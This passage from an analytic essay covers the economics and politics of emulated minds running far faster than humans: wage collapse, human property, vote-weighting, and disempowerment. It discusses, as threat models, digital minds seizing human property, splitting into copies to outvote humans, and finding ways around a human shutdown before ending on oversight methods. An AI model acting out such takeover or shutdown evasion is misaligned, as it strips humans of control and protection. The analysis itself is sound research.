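Economic growth over a thousand years depends on the era. At the farming-era rate, the economy would only slightly more than double, which would take a few weeks in Hanson's scenario. At the industrial rate, it would double about 67 times and end up 10<sup>20</sup> times larger. To grow that much in one year, it would have to double every five and a half days.

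It would also run short of energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse put human energy production at about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and say that solar farms in space could capture over a billion times as much sunlight as the Earth receives. Energy use could therefore grow by a factor of roughly 10<sup>13</sup>. For output to grow by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>, each unit of energy would have to produce ten million times as much value. A thousand years' worth of growth at the industrial rate may therefore never happen, whether quickly or slowly.

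*The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, predicts that physical production will start accelerating later than thinking and grow more slowly. It describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with current physical technology the robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, machines that build things on a very small scale might copy themselves in days or weeks.

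Even the middle stage would be astonishing by today's standards, because a doubling every year multiplies output about a thousandfold in a decade. For a mind running at 1,000×, however, each doubling would take a thousand subjective years. (How much biological humans would gain from this growth depends largely on what they own.)

The economist Bryan Caplan rejects all such forecasts. In a 2016 Econlib assessment of Hanson's book, he predicted that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone in a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year.

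Caplan's post doesn't name a specific shortage, which weakens his claim of "never". But an economy that doubles every month has to double its supply of every essential input every month or learn to do without it, so a single persistent shortage could prove him right about Hanson's figure.

### How quickly organisations change

Social bottlenecks are easier to identify. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to change how they work. They expect the last two to take decades, even if the methods improve arbitrarily fast.

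Their main historical example is electricity. Its benefits were hard to find in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, reorganised the work, and changed how they hired and trained people. They learned to do this by trial and error.

AI spread unevenly in its early years too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. They also compare AlphaZero, which learned board games in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Both improved by practising, but a car that makes mistakes on the road can kill people, so developers had to expand the practice slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor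 expect similar limits on experiments with drugs or economic policy, because societies won't let AI developers rapidly scale up trials on people.

The same two researchers have since put more weight on how powerful AI may become. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace, and they report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

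Kapoor and colleagues also say that finding a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, the next step is to ask whether regulators could redesign the trials or accept more computer testing. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar reply about experiments, but here the people who have to change are regulators, doctors and patients, who think at ordinary speed.

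The evidence from electricity applies most clearly to a world in which biological humans still run the organisations. A company staffed and managed by 1,000× minds could do 40 years of thinking about factory layouts in 15 days. It would still have to rebuild the factory and see whether the new layout worked, but it wouldn't have to wait for a generation of managers to retire. A society of fast minds might change its own laws in an afternoon, but a drug trial on biological humans would still last as long as their bodies took to respond.

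## What would biological humans earn and own?

An economy that doubled every month could make biological humans who lived off property very rich and leave those who lived off wages with nothing to live on.

### Why wages would fall

Skilled engineers earn a lot today because few people can do their jobs and a new engineer takes decades to raise and train. In an economy of emulations, an employer who needed another engineer could copy one. Suppose an emulation costs $10 an hour to run and engineers earn $100 an hour. Anyone who rents a computer and runs a copy makes $90 an hour, so people keep adding copies, and the copies compete for work by accepting less. Pay stops falling near $10, because adding another copy is no longer profitable.

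This happens only if the copies compete. If every emulated engineer were a copy of the same person, they could agree to hold out for higher pay. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand scanned people competed for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks to their minds were available. Governments could keep pay higher by limiting copying, but they would need worldwide agreement and a lot of surveillance.

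A biological human doing the same job as a digital mind would have to accept about the same pay, and people can't live on what it costs to power and cool a computer. For now, humans are far cheaper than the 5× emulation at $8,000 per subjective hour. If that price halved every two years, it would reach $20 after about 17 years and $1 after about 26. Between those two points, people in ordinary jobs would stop earning enough for food and rent.

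Machines have mostly raised wages so far. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a simple model to show how this could reverse. While machines do only a few jobs, they make the remaining jobs more valuable, as a faster lorry makes its driver worth more, so wages rise with output. Eventually a computer that replaces a worker earns its owner as much as a computer that does anything else. Investors then build both kinds, and wages fall with the price of computers. If computer prices halve every two years, and the other assumptions are cautious, the model's economy goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months, while wages halve every two years.

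### Falling wages or flat ones?

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a milder conclusion in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). In Restrepo's model, AI can do all economically valuable work, and a person's pay settles at what the computing power needed to replace them could earn elsewhere. If one chip could do an accountant's job and rented for $2 an hour, no employer would pay the accountant much more than $2 an hour. If the job took 50 chips, the accountant could earn $100 an hour.

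Average wages in this model end up higher than before such AI, but they stop rising as the economy grows. Growth comes from adding computers, while human work contributes a roughly fixed amount, so labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

Restrepo and Hanson make different assumptions about how the value of a computer changes as computers multiply. In Restrepo's model, output eventually grows in proportion to computing power, so an extra chip stays as useful as the last one and a person who can replace 50 chips keeps the same pay. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, which Epoch AI explains could make wages crash. If digital workers multiply faster than the factories, railways and other equipment they need, each extra worker adds less. Pay could still fall in Restrepo's model if software improves, because an accountant who can replace 50 chips this year might replace only five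 next year.

Wages can rise even when labour's share of output falls. If workers' share fell from 60% to 50% while output per worker rose by half, wages would rise by 25%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the US labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, and estimates that further automation would raise average wages. But that estimate depends on the ratio of capital to labour, and copying digital minds would change that ratio by letting the number of workers grow as fast as factories can build computers.

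### What speed adds to copying

Copying digital minds would cause most of the fall in wages. If a subjective hour costs the same at any speed, wages would fall about as far without any digital minds running faster than a person.

Speed would lower human wages less if digital minds couldn't be copied and each had to grow up and learn its job separately. A million of them running at 1,000 times human speed would do the work of at least a billion people, which would lower wages a lot. But nobody could quickly produce another million, so these minds could charge well above the cost of running them, and a human might still undercut them.

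Speed matters most in jobs that humans would lose even if they worked for free, such as trading on news. If a company publishes results that take a person ten minutes to read, a digital trader running at 1,000× human speed reads them in 0.6 seconds. By the time the person finishes, the digital trader has had about a week of subjective time to act on the news.

Hanson also expects programming and management to go to fast emulations, and suggests that one very fast programmer or a small team might spend a subjective lifetime on a single system. At 1,000×, five years of one programmer's work takes less than two days. A thousand human programmers could not match that by dividing up the job, because they would lose too much time to coordination. A human manager who took an hour to make a decision would keep a 1,000× team waiting for six subjective weeks.

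Human speed is fast enough for nursing, teaching children and other work whose pace depends on people's bodies or attention. With suitable robots, emulations running at human speed could also do much of this work, so biological humans would keep these jobs mainly where customers wanted a human.

Hanson's growth model allows for such a preference, for example because being served by a real person carries status. If human-only work earned 5% of all income, compared with the 25% that labour earns at the start, wages would first fall to a fifth of their old level. The economy would then double every 27 months and wages would rise with it, recovering after five or six years. This depends on the owners of capital continuing to want human service, which digital owners might not.

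### Retirement for everyone

In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that humans would have to retire "all at once". They could live well if they owned enough, because they would start out owning all the capital in a very fast-growing economy. He expects their share of the world's wealth to fall while their total wealth rises quickly.

Suppose humans own everything at the start, the economy doubles every month, as Hanson assumes, and human holdings double every 1.25 months. After a year, the economy has doubled 12 times and is 4,096 times larger. Human holdings have doubled 9.6 times, so humans are about 776 times richer, but their share has fallen to about 19% and digital minds own the other 81%. After a second year, humans are about 600,000 times richer than at the start, and their share is down to 3.6%.

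In this example, humans retain about 74% of the gains they would need each month to keep pace. A small change in that percentage makes a large difference.

| Share of each month's gains that humans keep | Human wealth after a year | Human share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,096 times the original | 100% |
| 99% | about 3,860 times | 94% |
| 74% | about 776 times | 19% |
| 50% | about 130 times | 3% |
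| 0% | unchanged | 0.02% |

People who were 776 times richer could buy far more of anything factories can make, but not necessarily more land. If land prices rose in step with the economy, humans as a group could afford only 19% as much land as before. Hanson makes a similar point about sea views in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. Absolute wealth is enough for most purposes, but richer bidders can still take the best coastline. Being outbid would become a serious problem if bidders in the fast economy wanted farmland for their computers.

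Hanson describes humans in this world as marginalised. Writing on Econlib, Caplan objects to that word. He argues that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90% of today's financial assets and housing, because they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". In a rejoinder on Econlib (2016), he compares humans to the majority shareholders of General Motors, who don't feel left out just because other people assemble the cars.

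In the reply *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that humans could own most of the emulation economy "for a while" and decide how to spend its spare resources. In the worked example, they would lose their majority after about five months. Hanson also doubts that ownership means control, and asks in a comment on Caplan's review how much control shareholders have over public companies today.

Caplan's other complaint is that Hanson hardly discusses biological humans. On Econlib, Caplan estimates that they get about 2% of the book and says an author who was truly neutral about whether emulations are people would have given them half. Hanson answers that very little happens to humans during an era that lasts a year or two. *The Age of Em* predicts that human life will mostly look as it did before, apart from outside changes such as wars, new products and different prices. Caplan calls this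 bizarre, since humans would become rich people of leisure almost overnight, and asks what would happen to their happiness, families, politics and religion. Hanson may be right that habits change little in a year, but humans' lives would still change a great deal if nearly everyone lost their job and property owners became hundreds of times richer in that time.

### Slow investors in fast markets

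Human owners would have to invest alongside traders who think much faster. If a human checked their investments once a month, a trader running at 1,000× human speed would experience 83 years between checks. If the human offered to sell shares at a fixed price, fast traders would accept mainly when the shares were worth more than that price. Slow investors would therefore do best by trading as little as possible.

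Many people already invest this way through index funds, which hold every company on a list in proportion to its value. The investor doesn't need to know which companies will do well, because other traders have already set the prices. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that this wouldn't be enough in an AI economy, because most growth during an economic revolution happens in new companies and no fund can buy a share of every start-up. The most successful start-ups may need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the shares. Hanson also expects private firms to do better in an emulation economy and groups of copies of the same person to pool their money, which would leave less for outsiders to buy.

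The essay's main historical example is the landowning aristocracy, which controlled most capital and most governments before the Industrial Revolution. Within 100 to 200 years it had become minor or irrelevant, even in countries that changed peacefully. If the economy doubles every 15 years, that period spans about 7 to 13 doublings, which would take 7 to 13 months in Hanson's economy.

Aristocrats held much of their wealth in farmland, so a more varied portfolio might do better. But the essay's rough guess is that established owners captured less than half of the new value during the Industrial Revolution and capture less than half today. If humans capture 50% of new value, the table puts their share of the economy at 3% after a year, though they would still be 130 times richer than at the start. The essay also predicts that most humans will live better than now while losing economic power.

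Humans could also pay fast minds to invest for them, but they would need to be careful about fees. At a 1,000× speedup, an economy that doubles every month grows by only about 0.8% per subjective year. A manager who charged 1% of the portfolio per subjective year would take more than the return and leave the client with about 18% of the original sum after one calendar year. Even a 0.17% fee would reduce the year's gain from 4,096-fold to the 776-fold gain in the worked example.

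Clients could insist on fees per calendar year, and competition between copied managers should keep those fees low. Clients would find it harder to notice a manager who favoured friends or sold assets too cheaply, because each calendar year would produce a thousand subjective years of accounts. A client might trust an emulation of themselves more, but after one calendar year it would have lived a thousand subjective years apart from them. They could restart it from a saved copy every day, but it would have to relearn the market each time.

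### People who own nothing

Many people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson says in the talk that they would run out of money and starve unless they had arranged insurance or some form of sharing beforehand. He recommends such arrangements, but expects only some places to make them. When cars replaced horses, most horses couldn't earn enough to cover their upkeep, and they had no savings.

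If growth were as fast as Hanson expects, people could live on the returns from very modest savings. If holdings grew by 74% a month, a person who needed $3,000 a month would need about $4,000 in savings, as long as living costs didn't rise. At 74% a year, they would need about $49,000, and at 5% a year, $720,000. People without much property would therefore be most at risk if wages collapsed well before growth took off.

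Inequality would also grow among people with savings. If two people started with the same amount, and one kept pace with the economy while the other's savings doubled every 1.25 months, the first would have more than five times as much after a year. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models how gaps like this, combined with luck that compounds over time, concentrate wealth.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that nearly all income will eventually go to capital, so income inequality would depend only on how capital is distributed. It compares universal basic capital, in which everyone owns some of the capital, with a universal basic income, in which owners keep their capital but pay a tax that funds payments to everyone. The two can produce the same after-tax incomes if the payments rise with total capital income. A payment fixed at half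 of today's average income would be worth about 0.01% of the average after average income had doubled twelve times.

The paper favours universal basic capital over a basic income partly because capital owners would have reasons to lobby against raising basic income payments, and to hide their wealth or move it abroad. A tax on the tokens that AI models process could reduce inequality at first but would soon stop working. A speed gap adds another risk to a basic income. If minds running a thousand times faster than humans ran the government and set a budget every subjective year, they would have a thousand chances per calendar year to stop raising the payments. Capital in people's own names wouldn't need regular approval, although its owners could still sell it or lose it.

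People in poor countries might have the least protection. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could reverse development strategies based on cheap labour. A country that lost its factory wages and owned few of the computers would have little to redistribute, and it couldn't easily tax capital held elsewhere.

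### Would the property last?

Human owners would be safe only if their legal rights survived a thousand subjective years of politics every calendar year. In England over the past thousand years, the Norman Conquest replaced almost the entire landowning class, and Henry VIII seized the monasteries' property. A human investor might face changes on that scale several times a year.

Hanson says the instability of the fast civilisation would limit the lifespans of slow retirees, both humans and emulations that had slowed down to save money. If a fast society running at 1,000× human speed had a revolution that wiped out retirees' savings once every 500 subjective years, a biological human would go through one every six months. A retired emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would go through one about every four subjective hours.

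Even so, Hanson thinks humans can reasonably hope to keep their property. Working people today could kill retirees and take everything they own, but they don't. One reason is affection, and another is that the courts, banks and contracts that protect retirees also protect everyone else, so an attack on retirees' savings would threaten the whole system. Many people find this other reason hard to accept. In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson describes giving a talk to about 70 retired people, many of whom still thought that only empathy protected them.

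Fast minds would have the same reason for restraint if their own property depended on the same laws. Hanson therefore recommends that humans and digital minds live intermingled and share institutions that treat them as similarly as possible. Retired emulations could be useful allies for humans, since they too would be slow, have large savings and be unable to defend themselves. But workers today know they will grow old, whereas Hanson acknowledges that no emulation expects to become a biological human. A law could therefore protect retired emulations without protecting humans.

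Caplan argues that even a small risk would add up quickly. If each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per calendar year would be about 40%. That figure requires about 100 generations a year, each lasting only ten subjective years at 1,000× human speed. With 25-year generations, there would be 40 a year, and the risk would be about 18% over one year and 33% over two. For the annual risk to be 1%, the risk per subjective year would have to be about one in 100,000.

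The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes the risk stays the same from one generation to the next. A legal system that had lasted for centuries might become harder to overturn. Hanson also expects most emulations to be mature workers who prefer peace to excitement, though he thinks their poverty could make war more likely. Caplan expects the risk to grow. Within a few generations, he argues, emulations would have their own identity and few social ties to humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing.

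Hanson replied that he never meant "a reasonable hope" as a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the emulation era. Caplan answered that, by this argument, humans were likely to be wiped out within a year, and asked whether the argument was wrong. A 40% risk is far too high to call human property secure, though it doesn't quite make extinction likely.

Caplan doesn't expect this, because he thinks people would choose to copy humble, obedient workaholics, who would leave humans in charge of business and politics. Hanson finds extreme submissiveness implausible and expects emulations to remain similar enough to people for human history to be a useful guide. If he is right, emulations might respect retirees' property as people do now, but they might also have revolutions.

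## Would biological humans keep political power?

Biological humans' wealth would depend on the laws that protect property, and therefore on who made those laws. Humans would make all of them at first, and digital minds would have no votes until humans gave them the vote. The question of votes arises only for digital minds with aims of their own, because an AI system that simply carried out its owner's wishes would add to the owner's influence without needing a vote.

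### Elections every 4,000 years

For a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human, a four-year term of office lasts 4,000 subjective years. A bill that takes six months to become law takes 500 subjective years, and a 12-hour polling day lasts 500 subjective days. If emulations have to retire after a few subjective centuries, as Hanson expects, none running at this speed would work long enough to vote in two consecutive elections.

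A government on this timetable couldn't provide everyday services to fast minds. If two fast firms disagreed about a contract and a human court took a year to decide, the verdict would come after a thousand subjective years. The firms would do better to hire an arbitrator who thinks at their speed. Other firms would do the same, and they would soon want common rules for choosing arbitrators, removing corrupt ones and enforcing decisions. Fast minds could build most of a legal system this way without any hostility to humans.

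Hutter distinguishes two ways a digital society could grow. In an inward explosion, it turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and outsiders lose track of its affairs but can otherwise carry on as before. In an outward explosion, it keeps taking more matter, so it competes with outsiders for resources. Hutter expects the outsiders to lose and thinks they could probably only flee. Separate institutions would therefore be fairly harmless to humans while the fast society kept to a fixed supply of land and energy. Hanson's emulation economy, which doubles every month or so, would soon outgrow a fixed supply.

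Fast and slow societies would therefore need some way to decide how much land, electricity and cooling water the fast cities could use. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, imagine a civilisation spread over many planets, with layers of government that demand less of their members the more planets they cover. A similar arrangement might let fast cities write their own contract law while a slower body with human members decides about land, energy and war. Technology has shaped governments before. *Reimagining Democracy* (2025) points out that European countries and the early American states are the size that people could govern with the technology of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

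The slower body would struggle to keep up, and haste could make its decisions worse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban Missile Crisis and believed that the Americans would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. The crisis lasted 13 days, which would give a digital negotiator running at 1,000 times human speed more than 35 subjective years to prepare.

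Fast and slow members would also disagree about what was worth waiting for. Human children spend about 13 years at school, so a taxpayer who thinks 1,000 times faster would wait 13,000 subjective years for the first class it funded to finish. Goldstein and Salib hope that beings who expect to live for millennia will take better care of the future. But a mind at that speed planning for a 300-year subjective career is looking less than four calendar months ahead, so it could be far-sighted by its own clock and still care little about what happens next year.

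### Counting votes

Suppose the world contains 8 billion biological humans and 100 million digital minds running at 1,000 times human speed. If every mind has one vote, the digital minds have about 1.2% of the votes. But they live through 100 billion subjective years in each calendar year, compared with 8 billion for the humans. If votes are proportional to subjective time, the digital minds have about 93%.

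| Voting rule | Digital population | Digital share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 100 million at 1,000× | 1.2% |
| One vote per mind | 100 billion at 1× | 93% |
| Votes proportional to subjective time | Either of these | 93% |
| One vote per scanned person, shared among the copies | Any number of copies of 1,000 people | 0.00001% |
| Half of all votes reserved for each group | Any | 50% |

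Under a rule of one vote per mind, digital minds could outvote humans without buying any more processors. If the computing power a mind needs is proportional to its speed, the hardware that runs 100 million minds at 1,000× human speed could run 100 billion at human speed. The digital minds could split into 100 billion slower minds before an election, cast 93% of the votes, and go back to full speed afterwards.

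Storing 100 billion minds at once would take a lot of extra memory, but the copies could run one after another instead. At 1,000× human speed, a mind that needs five subjective minutes to vote would finish in 0.3 seconds, so one computer could run 144,000 copies during a 12-hour polling day.

The copies would also tend to vote the same way. Goldstein and Salib point out that parents have little control over the details of their children's politics, while people who create AIs can adjust the AIs' preferences to match their own. Whoever could afford the most computing power could then buy the election. A waiting period for new voters would help only if the law measured it in calendar time. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 18 subjective years in less than a week, and would experience a wait of 18 calendar years as 18,000 years.

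Hanson concludes that one vote per emulation "works badly". In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy among emulations, a commenter argues that this rule would force a society either to restrict copying severely or to leave most copies without a vote. The rule is especially awkward if short-lived copies do most of the work, as Hanson expects, because a copy that exists for an hour could vote only if it happened to be running on polling day.

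Hanson considers speed-weighted voting feasible. A mind running at 1,000× human speed would have 1,000 votes. If it split into 1,000 copies running at human speed, each would have one vote, so nobody would gain votes by copying themselves. Unequal votes are already common where equality would make little sense. *Plurality* cites companies, where each share carries a vote, and federal bodies such as the European Union, which take account of population.

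Speed-weighted voting requires intrusive monitoring. Officials would need to know how fast every mind was running and make sure that nobody claimed the same hardware twice. An emulation can change speed whenever it has the hardware, so a check on polling day wouldn't be enough. But inspectors with that much access might be able to steal a copy of a mind, and Hanson expects most emulations to fear such theft because a thief could enslave or torture the copy.

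Another drawback of speed-weighted voting is that, if speed costs money, it allocates votes roughly in proportion to spending on computers. Biological humans can't speed up at any price, so their share of the votes would start at 7% and then fall. If the digital minds' hardware doubled every month, humans would have about 1% of the votes after three months and about 0.002% after a year.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. They argue that such limits on digital minds might be fair because we would probably accept similar ones for ourselves. If a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit births, and if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably stop them from winning elections that way. But Hanson expects most emulated workers to be copies of about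 1,000 people. Under vote-sharing, 100 million such workers would have about 1,000 votes between them, even if many had lived apart from their originals for centuries.

Goldstein and Salib suggest capping AIs' total share of the vote. If humans and digital minds each had half, each digital mind's vote would count as much as 80 human votes, but per subjective hour it would count only 0.08 times as much as a human's. Both sides could call that unfair. The advantage of a cap is that nobody could change the balance between the two groups by making copies or buying speed. Goldstein and Salib would also consider denying votes to AIs that merely do what particular humans want, limiting how fast AIs can reproduce, or requiring some random variation in new AIs' political views. They think many of these rules should be in the constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them.

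### Does an hour at 1,000× count as a thousand hours?

Weighting votes by speed would be easier to justify if an hour of happiness or pain for a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human mattered as much as 1,000 hours of it for a human. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. On this view, a digital mind that can afford faster hardware can buy far more life for its money than a person can.

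*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. A thousand copies might outweigh one person because there are more of them, even if each counts the same as anyone else. Speed would instead make a single mind count for as much as a thousand people, which is harder to accept.

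The usual argument for subjective time is a thought experiment. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2025) sets it out in detail before rejecting it. Tiny probes record everything in the nervous system of a woman, Simone, from birth to death. Engineers later use the recordings to simulate her life several times. Every simulation goes through the same steps and, if simulations can be conscious, has the same experiences. One takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but the simulated Simones can't tell the difference. It seems natural to conclude that their lives contain equal amounts of happiness and pain, and that clock time therefore can't be what matters.

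Mogensen replies that we can't say two lives feel the same at every moment without deciding which moments to compare. If we compare them by the clock, they feel very different, because after half an hour one Simone is middle-aged and the other is still a newborn. If we compare them by stage of life, we have already assumed that subjective time is the right measure. If we allow any one-to-one matching of moments, a steady pain that lasts one second matches an equally strong pain that lasts two, even though the longer pain is surely worse.

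Another argument is that the simulations all carry out the same computation, and a computation is defined by its steps, not by how long they take. Mogensen answers that experiences take time, so a description that leaves time out must be incomplete.

Mogensen also asks what it means for time to feel longer. One theory is that people notice how fast they are thinking compared with events around them. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. The student's thoughts may have sped up, but Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the person's other thoughts are faster.

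A second theory is that experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and that time feels longer when there are more of them. Extra frames might make pain worse if people were unconscious between frames, because they would fill some of the gaps with pain. But for a thousandfold speed-up to make pain a thousand times worse in this way, ordinary people would have to be unconscious for at least 99.9% of their waking lives. The pain would also be worse only because it filled more clock time.

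Readers raised a good objection to *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of the argument. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the delay between steps without slowing the signals inside it. If an operator paused a simulation for a year during a headache, few people would say the headache had lasted an extra year. A slow simulation also has pauses, though they are shorter and more frequent, and it's hard to see why those should count. A commenter on another page about Mogensen's work offers a version without computers, in which two identical brains undergo the same physical events, but one does so twice as fast.

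These objections make subjective time seem the better measure for simulations that differ only in speed, though they don't explain what felt duration is. Mogensen gives a 10% to 30% chance that differences in the rate of subjective experience matter morally, but says this estimate isn't very stable. Jason Schukraft, who studied the question in animals, gave 70%.

Even a 10% chance that an hour at 1,000× speed counts as 1,000 hours would give fast minds strong claims. With a 90% chance that it counts as only one, its average weight would be about 101. The 100 million digital minds in the voting example would then have 56% of the total weight, and the 8 billion humans would have 44%. This averaging lets unlikely but extreme possibilities dominate, which is a reason to be wary of the result.

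Voting power doesn't have to be proportional to how much welfare a voter has at stake. A 20-year-old usually has far more life ahead than a 60-year-old, but each gets one vote. A society could likewise accept that subjective time matters in how it treats digital minds without giving faster minds more votes.

### Fast rulers

Digital minds might not choose democracy for themselves. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations than among humans, partly because the rulers could run faster than their subjects. A human ruler has the same 24 hours as everyone else and has to rely on ministers and generals, who know more about their own departments and may want the ruler's job. In a society running at 1,000×, a ruler at 8,000× would have eight hours to think for every hour its subjects had, and almost 22 subjective years for every day biological humans had.

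The ruler could also give sensitive jobs to short-lived copies of themselves. A human general may spend years building a personal following, but a copy that exists only for a day has much less opportunity to plot.

Hanson's third reason is that rulers could reassure suspicious citizens without revealing secrets. Suppose a ruler says that a secret threat justifies emergency powers. The ruler and a citizen each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computer, which Hanson calls a "safe". The ruler's copy shows the citizen's copy the evidence, and only a single yes or no leaves the safe. The citizen learns whether they would have agreed, without learning what the evidence was. A biological human couldn't do this because nobody can copy them. They would have to send an emulation of themselves or trust someone else's answer.

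Fast rulers would have weaknesses too. At 8,000 times human speed, a ruler would grow too old for the job within weeks and have to hand over to a younger copy. Rivals could also buy speed, so it would help a ruler most if the ruler controlled who else could have it. Hanson thinks shifting alliances between groups of copies might dominate the politics of cities and firms, and Goldstein and Salib point out that AI agents may have goals that conflict with those of their leaders.

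### States that no longer need people

Even the harshest human dictators need people to carry out their orders, and soldiers and police sometimes refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence may do more than elections to make states serve their citizens. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars, staff offices and obey most laws voluntarily. To get educated workers and willing soldiers, they have had to provide schools and political rights. The paper cites South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where investment in education and the rule of law helped lead to democracy after two generations.

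If AI systems did the work, generated the tax revenue and ran the police, governments would have less reason to look after people. They could also take away people's rights more easily, because they would no longer need people's cooperation. Governments could come to rely on AI this much without anyone planning it. A ministry might take advice from AI because the advice was better, and an army might replace soldiers with AI because its rivals had. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted laws that politicians barely understood.

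Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The economy could likewise come to depend less on people. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output and wages are about 60%, so people now account for most of both demand and supply. If wages disappeared, the state could tax AI profits and share them out, but people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer relied on them.

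This argument doesn't require fast minds. Cheap AI workers at human speed could make people unnecessary too. A large speed difference would make the problem harder to notice and correct:

- **Protest:** If people called a demonstration in the morning for that evening, ten hours later, a security service running at 1,000× would have 14 subjective months to prepare.
- **Law:** A fast legislature that passed 50 laws per subjective year would pass about 137 per calendar day.
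- **Culture:** Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could refine harmful ideologies faster than societies learn to resist them. At 1,000×, a team of propagandists could work on a message for 2.7 subjective years between one evening's news and the next.

The process might also stop looking gradual, because a fast society could go through a century of change in a few weeks.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is fair because fast minds still need chips and electricity, which a society with failing institutions might have trouble supplying. But a breakdown that stopped AI progress could also hurt people, so it would not be much of a safeguard.

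### Votes, ownership and constitutions

Goldstein and Salib think Kulveit and colleagues underestimate democracy. They argue that if AI replaced most workers, most voters would support taxing its profits and sharing them out, because voters don't want to starve. People would then have money to spend, so companies would still have reasons to make what people want.

They also reject the comparison with oil states. Hazem Beblawi's work on rentier states, which Kulveit and colleagues use, describes countries that live mainly on income from abroad and need few citizens to collect it. If citizens owned the AI systems, the state would depend on their taxes, and they could threaten to stop production if it mistreated them. Even if one private company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to tax the company heavily or take it over. Norway has large oil revenues, and its government still responds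 to its citizens.

These replies are strongest if elections still decide who governs and human owners can still control what they own. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections might continue without deciding much. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Its example shows that existing institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they could survive if the state no longer needed human soldiers and officials.

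Speed further weakens the arguments that humans could keep power through ownership or elections. If human owners took a week to agree to shut down a digital workforce running at 1,000× human speed, the workforce would have 19 subjective years to find a way around the shutdown. Humans' share of ownership could also shrink quickly if other investors earned higher returns. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters don't need to understand policy in advance, since they can remove a government when things go badly. But if elections came every four years, digital minds running at 1,000× could live under a bad government for 4,000 subjective years before voters could remove it.

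Humans would do better to settle the most important rules before digital minds became powerful. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that agreements to share power may be possible only if people make them beforehand. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) similarly recommends that governments pass taxes on AI use while they still have reasons to care about their citizens.

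Humans and digital minds could strike a bargain because humans could live very well on a tiny share of a much larger economy. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that gain more well-being from them, or 99.99% to those digital minds and 0.01% to humans. If the aim is to maximise total well-being, the third option is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. For ordinary humans, it might be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer. Both sides would give up little by accepting the third option to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

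The digital minds would then have to keep the bargain. The US Constitution has lasted about 240 years, and a society running at 1,000× would live through that much time in about three months. A guarantee that protects someone born today for 80 years would have to last through 80,000 subjective years of the digital minds' politics, about 16 times as long as people have had writing.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and will design later generations to want the same. This might last longer than a written promise, but it would mean choosing the political loyalties of new minds before they exist. Parents and schools already teach children to respect existing institutions, but Shulman and Bostrom note that genetically engineering children to have particular attitudes would be much more controversial, even if it were safe.

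## Could slow humans oversee fast minds?

A bargain between humans and digital minds would protect humans only if humans could tell whether the digital minds were keeping it. That requires oversight, which means learning what a mind is doing, judging it, and changing or stopping it before the outcome is fixed.

Oversight can be more or less detailed. If a digital mind managed a company's money, the human owners could:

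- approve each action, so that no payment leaves until a person has agreed to it
- audit samples, by examining some of the payments afterwards
- judge results against set rules, for example that the accounts must balance and no customer may owe more than $1 million
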